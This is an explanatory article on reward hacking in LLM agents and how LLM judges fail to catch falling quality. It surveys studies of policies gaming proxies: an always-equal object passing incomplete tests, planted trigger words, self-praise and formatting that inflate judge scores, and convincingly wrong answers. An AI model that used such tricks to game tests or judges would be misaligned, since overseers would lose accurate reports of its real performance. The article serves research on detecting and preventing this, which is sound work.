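# Reward hacking and silent policy degradation in LLM agents: how scores rise while quality falls, and why an LLM judge alone does not catch it

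## Policies, proxy metrics and judges: the parts of the problem

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises its measured score without doing the underlying work any better. It is a particular worry for agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps, because developers improve agents by scoring them and keeping whatever scores higher. If a higher score no longer means better work, the agent can get worse while its score keeps rising.

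In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained language models to write programs for contest problems and rewarded each program by the fraction of tests it passed. The tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. One let a program pass without solving the problem by returning an object that compares as equal to anything. The pass rate on these tests climbed to 0.86, so anyone watching only that number would have chosen the final version. On a complete set of tests kept out of training, the pass rate peaked at 0.49 near training step 100, then fell to 0.12.

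An agent's policy is whatever determines what it does in a given situation. This includes the model's weights (its learned numerical parameters), its prompt, its stored memory and the software around the model. In this experiment, training changed the policy only by changing the weights. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats evaluating an agent as testing the model and its surrounding software together.

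An optimisation loop is any process that repeatedly changes the policy and keeps the changes that score better. It doesn't have to find the best possible policy. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) require only a search that produces a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher-scoring ones.

The score is the proxy metric. It stands in for true quality, meaning how well the work serves its intended purpose, because true quality usually takes a lot of work to measure. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot. Developers would like to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so they settle for a measure such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor.

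The proxy for contest programs was a set of tests. Much of what people want from agents has no such tests, and the proxy is then often another language model's evaluation.

### How an LLM judge works

An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output or conduct. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) expresses the basic version as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$. The judge receives the item to evaluate, $x$, and some context, $C$, and returns a verdict, $\hat{y}$, which may be a number, a preference between two candidates or a written critique. The context often includes a rubric, which is a written list of scoring criteria.

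In a common procedure, the judge evaluates a response one criterion at a time. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this procedure as its reference setting. For each criterion, the judge receives the original request, the response and that criterion, writes a short critique, and ends with "true" or "false". Each criterion has a weight, and the final score is the sum of the weights of the criteria judged true, divided by the sum of all the positive weights. Some teams ask for a rating from 0 to 10 instead, some put the verdict before the critique, and some send the whole rubric in one call to save money.

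Suppose a company uses a judge to grade a customer-service agent on a refund request, with three criteria adapted from a sample in Anthropic's guide. The judge checks whether the agent showed empathy (weight 1), explained the resolution clearly (weight 2), and based its answer on the refund policy it had looked up (weight 2). If the judge accepts the first two and rejects the third, the score is 3/5, or 0.6. A warm, clear message based on the policy would score 1.0, even if the refund never went through. Anthropic's sample covers that case with a separate check of the refund's status in the company's records.

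Developers use LLM judges mostly because the alternatives are worse for this kind of work. Human review is slow and costly, and reviewers disagree. You and colleagues consider these problems especially limiting when scoring has to run continuously during training. Older automatic metrics compare an output with a reference answer or a fixed rule, so they need a task with a definite target, which a research report lacks. Anthropic points out that "comprehensive" and "well-sourced" mean different things for a market scan than for a scientific paper. A language model can quickly apply loosely worded criteria to thousands of such reports, and on many open-ended tasks its judgments come close to human ones.

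Because of that success, developers now use judges' verdicts as training rewards as well as for comparing finished systems. For comparison, a judge needs to be accurate on typical outputs. For training, it must also be accurate on the unusual outputs that optimisation can produce as it raises the score.

A basic judge also receives only $x$ and $C$, so it cannot check files, database records or live web pages unless someone includes their contents. An agent's transcript, the full readable record of its run, may end with "Your flight has been booked" even if the airline's database holds no reservation.

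### What counts as a hack

Beigi and colleagues give a definition that works on single outputs. Let $x$ be a task and $a$ the agent's answer. Let $R(x,a)$ be the proxy score and $R^*(x,a)$ the true score, both between 0 and 1. The answer is a hack when

$$R(x,a) \geq \tau_R \quad \text{and} \quad R^*(x,a) \leq \tau_G,$$

where $\tau_R$ is a high threshold and $\tau_G$ a low one. In practice they put the first at 0.8 and the second at 0.1. So a hack is an answer that the proxy passes comfortably and that is nearly worthless.

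The definition requires $R^*$, which can be hard to obtain. A complete test suite supplies it for a contest program, but a research report needs a reference label, meaning a trusted answer or a human verdict, and no team has the resources to produce one for every output. The definition is therefore easy to apply in a controlled experiment but hard to apply to a deployed agent.

The thresholds are also a choice, and they exclude a lot of bad work. The researchers class a program that passes 80% of the incomplete tests and 30% of the complete ones as "narrow-honest", not as a hack. Such programs became more common before outright hacking took over. The true pass rate was already falling after about step 100, but the hack rate did not stay above 25% until about step 164. A team that counted only hacks would have noticed the decline late.

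The definition of reward hacking does not require any intent to deceive. Amodei and colleagues write of an agent that finds a flaw in its reward function, "From the agent's point of view, this is not a bug". To the agent, the flaw is a way of getting reward that works. Skalse and colleagues cite an evolved electronic circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own oscillation. The circuit could not intend to deceive, but the selection process kept it because it scored well.

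Reviewers can read a language model's reasoning, but early in training it looks innocent too. In one example from step 40 of the contest-programming experiment, the model said it used the always-equal object because this would ensure equality with the target. When the researchers classified the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacked programs, 82% of it at step 40 treated the programs as correct solutions. By step 200 that share had dropped to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged that the program did not solve the task. Stated reasoning is imperfect evidence of anything like intent, but a reviewer who searched the early runs for admissions of cheating would have found few.

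### Noise, contamination and plain inability

A misleading score can have other causes, and it is worth keeping them apart because the remedies differ.

Judge noise means either that a judge disagrees with itself or that it makes random errors around the right verdict. Zhang and colleagues measure the first kind by giving a judge the same response and criterion five times and averaging the agreement over the ten possible pairs of answers. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports substantial noise even for advanced models when they check the work of research and coding agents. Pure noise pushes scores up about as often as down, so repeated calls help to average it out, but they don't help against a hack that the judge accepts every time. Noise can also inflate scores, because a loop that keeps the highest of many noisy scores will record "improvements"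 that are only luck.

Benchmark contamination means that a model's training data included test questions or answers. The model then scores well through recall, and its score overstates how it would do on new problems. This can happen before anyone optimises against the benchmark. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats contamination as a question of what conclusions a benchmark score can support. It treats saturation, where the top models score so closely that small differences mean little, in the same way.

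When an agent can't do a task and the proxy works, the score is low and the team knows the agent failed. Unintentional mistakes are harder to classify when thin tests happen to pass them, since a wrong program that passes by accident can meet the threshold definition just as well as one that exploits a loophole. Somebody has to look at how the program passed, because the two scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. More generally, Ulurmak and Kurban caution that the symptom of a proxy failure does not identify the mechanism behind it.

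Proxies can also score good work too low. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the user better than the expected solution, but the test marked it as a failure.

### From Goodhart's law to silent degradation

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the underlying problem in 1975, when he observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The familiar wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2016 Amodei and colleagues listed reward hacking among five practical research problems in AI safety. In their example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes, and one rewarded for the amount of cleaning supplies it used might pour bleach down the drain.

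The first formal definition, published in 2022, applies to whole policies, while the threshold definition applies to single answers. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Suppose a robot cleans a house whose attic, bedroom and kitchen are equally worth cleaning. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy gives a higher score for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the robot earns equal reward for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, because the kitchen is the only unrewarded room and is never worth more than a rewarded one.

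Such simplifications are no longer safe once the set of possible policies includes every random mixture of actions. The only unhackable pairs are then those in which one of the two rewards is constant, and therefore useless. This result shows that hacking is possible, but not how likely a given optimisation loop is to find the bad policy. The paper also calls its own definition conservative.

A later definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues in 2024, is closer to what a team running an agent would care about. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, the proxy must correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, which makes it reasonable to optimise. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy.

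In practice, this appears as silent policy degradation, a fall in true quality after a change of policy while the monitored scores hold steady or rise. The phrase is descriptive, not an established technical term. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists "reward gaming", "specification gaming" and "reward overoptimisation" as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. "Silent" means that the monitoring does not show the fall. For example, the collapse from 0.49 to 0.12 was obvious on the complete tests but did not show on the incomplete ones. According to Wang and colleagues, when large models fail, their outputs usually look good under evaluation but miss what people wanted, rather than collapsing on the task entirely. This kind of failure is hard to spot from a dashboard.

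Reward hacking often causes silent degradation, but either can happen without the other. An agent that could never do a task loses no quality when it starts faking the results. An agent can also degrade without exploiting a loophole, by dropping a useful step that no metric covers.

### Three ways a policy changes

Retraining changes the model's weights. In the method Zhang and colleagues use, the model writes eight responses to each query, a judge scores them, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely, so the model gradually produces more of whatever the judge rewards.

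Edits to an agent's prompt or memory don't change the model's weights. An engineer rewrites an instruction, runs the test suite and keeps the new version if it scores higher. Software can do the same automatically, and an agent can store notes from past tasks that shape later ones. This is an optimisation loop even though nobody is training a model, because it has candidates, scores and a rule that keeps the higher scorer. An Anthropic guide recommends starting with difficult tests because they give a team "a hill to climb". The same guide describes teams whose users say the agent feels worse after a change, and who have no way to check except to guess.

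The shortest feedback loop takes place within a single run. A judge criticises a draft and the agent revises it, or the agent produces several drafts and the judge picks one. The effect disappears when the run ends, unless something writes it to memory. Zhang and colleagues found that both methods improved responses to medical and scientific questions, so feedback from a judge isn't harmful in itself. The risk is false acceptance, where the judge passes a wrong or poor output. If a judge wrongly passes one poor answer in twenty, an agent that can write only poor answers has about a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted in twenty independent attempts.

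## How optimisation drives the score and the quality apart

An agent that gets a poor answer past a judge on its twentieth try was lucky, and luck doesn't carry over to the next task. An optimisation loop does lasting damage when it finds something that works on the judge every time. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, capture the difference by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

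$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true quality of the output, $B$ is the judge's bias, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Bias means any consistent preference for features that don't improve the output, such as length or flattery.

Reward hacking then has a definition in terms of change over time. It happens when the average bias rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls:

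$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[B] > 0 \quad \text{while} \quad \frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{true}}] \leq 0$$

Noise averages to zero, so the change in the average score equals the change in bias plus the change in quality. When quality falls but bias grows by more, the average score rises. The degradation is silent because the dashboard shows an improvement.

An invented example shows how little has to change. An agent answers half of its questions correctly, and a judge accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The judged score is

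$$0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.05 = 0.50$$

This equals the true quality, because the judge's wrongful rejections and its false acceptances cancel out. After some optimisation the agent is right only 45% of the time, but its wrong answers are now more convincing, and the judge accepts 30% of them:

$$0.45 \times 0.95 + 0.55 \times 0.30 = 0.5925$$

The score has gone up by 9.25 points and the quality has gone down by 5. The average bias has grown from zero to 14.25 points. About 28% of the answers that the judge accepts are now wrong, up from 5%.

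The judge itself did not change in this example, but its false acceptance rate rose because the agent started sending it different wrong answers. If the rate had stayed at 5%, the score would have been $0.05 + 0.90q$, where $q$ is the share of right answers, and it would have fallen to 45.5% as quality fell. So a judge with fixed error rates can be inaccurate and still give scores that rise and fall with quality. The judge's measured accuracy would have been 95% before optimisation and about 81% afterwards.

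### The rise-then-fall curve

The best-known measurement of this effect predates the use of LLM judges as training rewards. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained on human choices between pairs of answers to give any answer a score. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers that the gold model had labelled.

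They then optimised a policy against each proxy, once with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights, and once with best-of-$n$ sampling, where the model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. With both methods, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Let $d$ be the distance that the policy has moved from its starting point (technically, the square root of the KL divergence between the two policies). The gold score followed

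$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly optimisation improves quality at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the gains turn into losses. In the best-of-$n$ case, quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain is gone by $d = \alpha/\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for $n$ up to 60,000. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$, so optimisation could go further before quality fell. Policy size had little effect on where quality peaked, although the researchers tried only two sizes.

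*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula for this curve also fits training methods that use no separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation, the falling part of the curve, as the regime in which true reward strictly decreases as proxy reward increases.

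Noise alone can't produce the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$. Under fairly mild assumptions, Gao and colleagues show that picking an output with an above-average score gives an expected true gain of

$$\text{true gain} = \text{score gain} \times \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If the noise in the score varies as much as the quality does, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better, and the other point is luck. The fraction of the gain that reflects quality is never negative, so selecting harder on a noisy score still improves quality, but by less than the score rises.

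Since the gold score did fall, the researchers attribute most of the decline to a different cause. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers unlike those the proxy learned from, where the patterns it learned no longer predict quality. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping. This is bias in the terms of the decomposition, and it is an awkward kind because optimising for the proxy does improve quality at first.

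The formulas may not apply directly to LLM judges. The reward models in this study did not reason about an answer or work through a rubric, and the gold standard was itself a model. Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to actively manipulate a proxy, and warned that the curve might not hold for models that could.

### Noise slows training, bias steers it

Many current experiments, including most of those below, use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. It makes an answer more likely only if it beat the average of its group, meaning all the answers that the model wrote to the same prompt. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give the quantity that drives each update as

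$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G) + \epsilon}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$ in a group of $G$, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Under this formula, a judge's bias can steer training only if some answers to the same prompt trigger it and others don't. If the judge adds 0.2 to every answer, the group's average also rises by 0.2, so each answer's score relative to that average stays the same.

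Random checker errors shrink the average reward gap between right and wrong answers. If the checker accepts wrong answers at a rate $\rho^+$ and rejects right ones at a rate $\rho^-$, the gap falls from 1 to $1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$. For the judge in the worked example, the gap before optimisation is 0.90. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show mathematically that learning slows as the gap shrinks, stops when it reaches zero, and goes backwards when it is negative. Only a very bad checker, one whose two error rates add up to at least 1, has a gap of zero or less.

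Experiments mostly support the theory that random reward errors only slow learning. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a model trained with flipped rewards for 40% of the questions still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, against 75.9% with correct rewards. But in the same study, a Llama model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed.

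Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared noise and bias directly in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which an exact checker is easy to write, and introduced controlled errors into the checker. The model solved 20.6% of the problems before training and 85.6% after training with the exact checker. It still solved 82.2% after training with a checker that also accepted half of all wrong answers at random.

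Then they made the checker accept any answer that contained a particular word. The model ended at 64.3% when the trigger was "Certainly" and at 0.6% when it was "python".

The two words did such different amounts of damage because they came with different behaviour. Under the "Certainly" rule, the model started its answers with the word and then mostly did correct arithmetic. Once nearly every answer contained the word, all the answers in a group earned full reward, so there was no difference in reward to learn from and learning stalled. Under the "python" rule, the model wrote Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number as the supposed output. Each reward for such an answer moved the policy further from methods that worked.

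To measure this, Egashira and colleagues calculated the conditional advantage of each trigger, which is how far above or below their group's average a perfect checker would have put the answers containing it. Triggers with a positive value usually led to a plateau, while those with a negative value led to collapse if they were common at the start and mostly faded away if they were rare. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a different small model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, and its results looked much like those with the exact checker.

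The consistency of the "python" trigger also mattered. When it worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it, and training came close to the result with the exact checker. Half of the wrong answers containing the word still earned reward, but solving the problem was a more reliable way to earn it.

The checker's average error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another variant, the checker accepted answers that were slightly above or below the correct one. Allowing errors on only one side halved the accepted range and lowered the initial false acceptance rate, but it made the final model worse, probably because training now rewarded systematic overestimates or underestimates.

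Real checkers with gaps don't necessarily behave like this. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports on training with test suites whose gaps arose naturally, and false acceptances did not multiply in any of the families it studied. The suites still leaked reward, and in one run close to half of the leaked reward went to programs with real bugs. A plausible reason that false acceptances did not multiply is that each gap let through particular wrong programs for a particular task, so the policy had no general trick to learn. Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their 58 studies that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

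### The CHERRL experiment

A keyword rule is a crude model of an LLM judge, and arithmetic is very different from medical advice. To study rubric-based training on open-ended tasks, Wang, Hao and colleagues needed to observe $B$ and $r_{\text{true}}$ separately, but an ordinary judge gives only their sum. In June 2026 they published CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL), a set-up in which they built the bias themselves.

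CHERRL uses two judges, both running on the model Qwen3.5-27B. One scores a response against the rubric on a scale from 0 to 1, and this counts as the clean score. The other looks for a single planted feature and returns a bonus of 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't. The policy trains on the combination:

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The bonus is large enough that a response's reward rises from 0.9 to 1.0 when it gains the planted feature, even if its clean score drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

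The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with GRPO on two sets of tasks. HealthBench consists of medical questions with rubrics, and VerInstruct consists of instructions with constraints that can be verified. They planted four biases:

- lexical, a preference for certain words (the "empower" family on VerInstruct, closings like "feel free" on HealthBench)
- tone, a preference for polite or reassuring closing phrases
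- self-praise, where the response commends itself
- format, a preference for a strict three-part structure

Four biases on two datasets make eight settings.

Dating the start of hacking took some care, because training curves are noisy and two people could look at the same plot and pick different steps. The researchers combined two signals. The reward gap $G(t)$ is the average difference between the biased and clean scores at training step $t$:

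$$G(t) = \overline{J}_{\text{biased}}(t) - \overline{J}_{\text{unbiased}}(t)$$

where a bar means the average over all outputs at that step. Since the only difference is the bonus, $G(t)$ is half the share of outputs that earned it.

The shortcut prevalence $M(t)$ is the percentage of outputs with a biased score of at least 0.99 that contain the planted feature, as detected by fixed text patterns rather than the biased judge. A response that receives the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that threshold, so $M(t)$ will tend to overstate how common the shortcut is among all outputs.

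The onset is the first step at which both signals, smoothed over five steps, have each crossed their threshold. Any one pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so the researchers tried twelve, combining gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with prevalences of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. They used the most common onset step, choosing the earlier one in a tie, and reported the full range. At a gap of 0.10, a fifth of all outputs are already earning the bonus, so the onset marks when hacking has become established, which is later than the first hacked output.

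Six of the eight settings produced hacking. In each, the proxy score kept rising while the clean score fell or levelled off.

| Setting | Onset (step) | Range over 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
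| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The model never learned to exploit the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that it rarely produced those features on those tasks and might have found them with much more training. This is plausible because exploitation began late in other settings. A team that stopped at step 400 would have recorded both self-praise settings as safe.

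### How a policy finds a bias, and how fast it exploits it

The researchers explain the differences between the runs with two factors. Discoverability is how soon the policy finds a bias, which they measure by the onset. Exploitability is how fast the shortcut spreads after that.

They explain discoverability with the odds ratio in the table. To calculate it, they took the outputs from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and divided the odds of finding the planted feature in successful responses (a clean score above 0.5) by the odds in unsuccessful ones. A ratio of 1 means the feature was equally common in both. The ratio for self-praise was 0.53, so the odds of finding it in a successful response were about half those in an unsuccessful one.

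Features with a low ratio took longer to find. This makes sense under GRPO, because a response that praises itself but does the task badly starts with a lower reward than others in its group, and the bonus has to make up the difference. A reassuring closing on a medical answer doesn't have this disadvantage. The pattern also fits the arithmetic experiments, where a trigger's effect depended on how it correlated with correct answers.

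The evidence for this pattern is thin. It rests on six runs, and the lexical bias on VerInstruct has the highest ratio but only the third-earliest onset. The researchers repeated two settings with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 and concluded that the relationship held, but at both bonuses the setting with the higher ratio had the later onset. With a bonus of 0.3, the format bias on VerInstruct had a ratio of 0.88 and an onset at step 316, while the lexical bias on HealthBench had a ratio of 0.79 and an onset at step 133. The ratio does seem to separate self-praise from the other biases, but it is not a reliable way to predict the onset of a new bias.

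How easily the model can produce a feature explains how exploitable that feature is. In five of the six hacked settings, the shortcut spread quickly, growing by at least 40% over the 100 steps after onset. The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, over 300 trials, it succeeded 100% of the time for the lexical bias, 98.67% for tone, 95% for self-praise and 66% for format.

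Raising the bonus did not help the model get past this. The format shortcut took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0, while the lexical shortcut on HealthBench went from 20% to 60% in at most 29 steps. Only one kind of bias was slow, so this explanation also needs more cases to support it. But if difficulty held the format shortcut back, a more capable model would exploit it sooner.

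### What the hacked models lost

A falling clean score during training could be a quirk of the clean judge, so the researchers also tested the finished models on benchmarks. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training with the clean judge. With the lexical bias it reached 44.4 and with the tone bias 43.2, so most of the gain from training disappeared. With the self-praise bias it fell to 36.1, well below its starting score.

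All three hacked models trained on VerInstruct got worse at following instructions, the skill they were being trained on. Their starting score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, was 31.7. Clean training raised it to 33.3, while training with either the lexical or the format bias lowered it to 27.3, and training with self-praise lowered it to 23.7.

Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that relies on an LLM judge, showed no sign of the problem. The self-praising VerInstruct model scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the model with clean training. The HealthBench models with the lexical and tone biases scored 10.5 and 10.7, compared with 10.6 after clean training.

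Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the hacked style also misled the benchmark's judge, but they didn't test this. Arena-Hard may instead measure general abilities that the training didn't affect. The benchmark did catch some of the decline, with the self-praising HealthBench model dropping to 8.5 and the VerInstruct model with the format bias to 7.0. The use of an LLM judge can't be the whole explanation, because the clean judge in the experiment was also a language model. It detected the decline that the biased reward concealed because it didn't share the planted bias.

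That argument depends on the clean judge being accurate, which was checked only on a small sample. Two of the researchers used the same rubrics to score responses from 24 randomly chosen evaluation steps, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is reasonably close, but people using the same rubric would not notice if its criteria were wrong.

CHERRL's main limit is that the researchers planted each bias and made it worth half of the quality scale. The runs therefore show how a policy finds and exploits a consistent preference, but not how often ordinary judges have preferences that strong. Other teams have reported self-praise and length bias in training with ordinary judges, so the planted biases are plausible. However, a real judge has many overlapping biases, and CHERRL tested one at a time. It also used only one policy model and one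 judge model. Gupta and Joshi list it among several central results in the field that rest on a single training seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. The known onsets of hacking are still useful for testing detection methods, and the researchers used them to evaluate an agent that looks for hacking in training logs.

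## How an LLM judge is exploited

The CHERRL researchers planted the biases that their model learned to exploit. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unplanted weakness in an ordinary judge, which came to light by chance in one run of a project on training models to abstain when a question has no answer.

### A run that jumped from 5% to 95%

The project did 16 training runs, trying four mixtures of rewards on each of four models. In the run that went wrong, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and graded it correct, incorrect or not attempted. A correct grade earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. The grading prompt was long and contained many worked examples. OpenAI had written it for SimpleQA, its benchmark of short factual questions.

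Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, which none of them trained on. This run's SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps, then rose to about 95% over the next few hundred. Its HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% over the same period. None of the other 15 runs showed a similar jump.

The SimpleQA questions were a holdout, which can show whether a model has merely memorised the old questions. But GPT-4o graded the new answers too, so the holdout can't expose a trick that works on that judge whatever the question is.

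To check whether the answers were right, Su searched each response for the reference answer or its significant words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, the judge marked 47 responses (31.3%) correct, but only 10 (6.7%) contained the reference answer. For the untrained Qwen3-4B, the judge marked 5.3% correct and 8.0% contained the reference answer. Training therefore raised the judged score about sixfold, while the share containing the reference answer hardly changed. On HotpotQA, the judge accepted 50.7% of the trained model's responses, but only 16.0% contained the reference answer.

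The 95% and the 31.3% are both judged scores from the same run, but the 95% is the peak of a curve recorded during training, while the 31.3% is the finished model's score on the fixed sample. The post doesn't explain why the score fell so far in between, and it gives no reference check for the peak. Its opening summary describes the 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, but its table shows that it is a share of all responses.

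String matching is a rough measure, because a response can mention the reference answer and then conclude something else, or give the right answer in different words. In one of the other runs, 10.0% of responses contained the reference answer while the judge accepted only 4.7%. The two measures can therefore differ by several points without any hacking, but in the hacked run they differed by almost 25 points.

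### Was it the formatting?

Random variation in grading could not explain the result. Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five more times, and the SimpleQA scores all fell between 32.0% and 34.0%. Across the two benchmarks, 95–97% of responses got the same grade every time.

The responses were much longer than those of the other runs and were full of headers, bold text and bullet points. On HotpotQA, 55% of them contained an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 13% in any other run.

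To test whether this style was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headers, bullets and structure to existing responses without changing the answers. The usual judge then graded the new versions. Su repeated the test with GPT-5 as the reformatter. If the scores depended only on the answers, they should have stayed the same.

| Model | Benchmark | Original | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
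|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | SimpleQA | 4.7% | 16.7% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, hacked | SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixed rewards | HotpotQA | 24.0% | 36.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, hacked | HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

When GPT-4o reformatted their responses, the models that hadn't hacked the judge gained about 7 to 17 points. The hacked model lost points in three of its four tests. Su takes this as a sign that it had already settled on the style the judge scored highest, so any change lowered its score. The fourth test, SimpleQA, doesn't fit that explanation, because the hacked model's responses gained 10 points, nearly as much as the other models' did.

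Formatting probably explains only part of the gap. It raised the untrained model's SimpleQA score by 12 to 15 points, but the hacked model was 26 points ahead. The invented context sections, which are content rather than formatting, may account for some of the rest. The test is also flawed, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 can answer many of these questions and could have added correct facts while reformatting the responses. The post doesn't report rerunning the string match on the reformatted versions, which would have settled this.

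All of this comes from a blog post about a single run. Su later switched to a five-line grading prompt and hasn't seen the behaviour since, but it had appeared in only one of 16 runs.

### Wrong answers that look right

Controlled experiments that check responses against exact answers show the same gap between judged and true scores. They also show that a hack can work without any embellishment.

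Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had Qwen3-4B answer school mathematics problems, judge its own answers without seeing the solutions, and train on those verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The wrong answers it accepted became shorter on average, and were cleanly laid out but contained bad arithmetic. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, the judge's scores did not inflate.

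The size of that gap depends on the set-up. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the model from reasoning step by step, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing. When Qwen3 models could reason normally, they were right at least three-quarters of the time before this training, and the gap afterwards was only about 9 to 13 points.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) gives an example of a wrong answer that an LLM judge accepted. In the problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The model correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41. The judge was a larger model from the same family.

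Over 150 training steps, that judge went from accepting 66% of the model's answers to new problems to accepting 78%. The model's accuracy was 61% at both the start and the end. With the same training recipe and a reward for correct answers, accuracy rose by about 5 points, so the model was capable of improving.

These judges had no reference answer, so they had to work out whether 31 was right. GPT-4o had one in Su's run and only needed to compare the policy's answer with it, but it still made mistakes. A policy can learn to cause errors in that comparison too.

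### Errors that give an optimiser a direction

Factual and mathematical answers are at least easy to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running systems that automatically rewrote prompts and kept the higher-scoring versions. The work was mostly contract review and compliance checking, with some code quality assessment. Three of the judge errors in the report are consistent enough for an optimiser to exploit.

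The judge was lenient towards tidy code. One backend service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which would eventually crash the program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style and naming, while a human expert gave it 1. A library contained live passwords in its source code and silently discarded every error. The judge scored it 4 and described the error handling as defensive.

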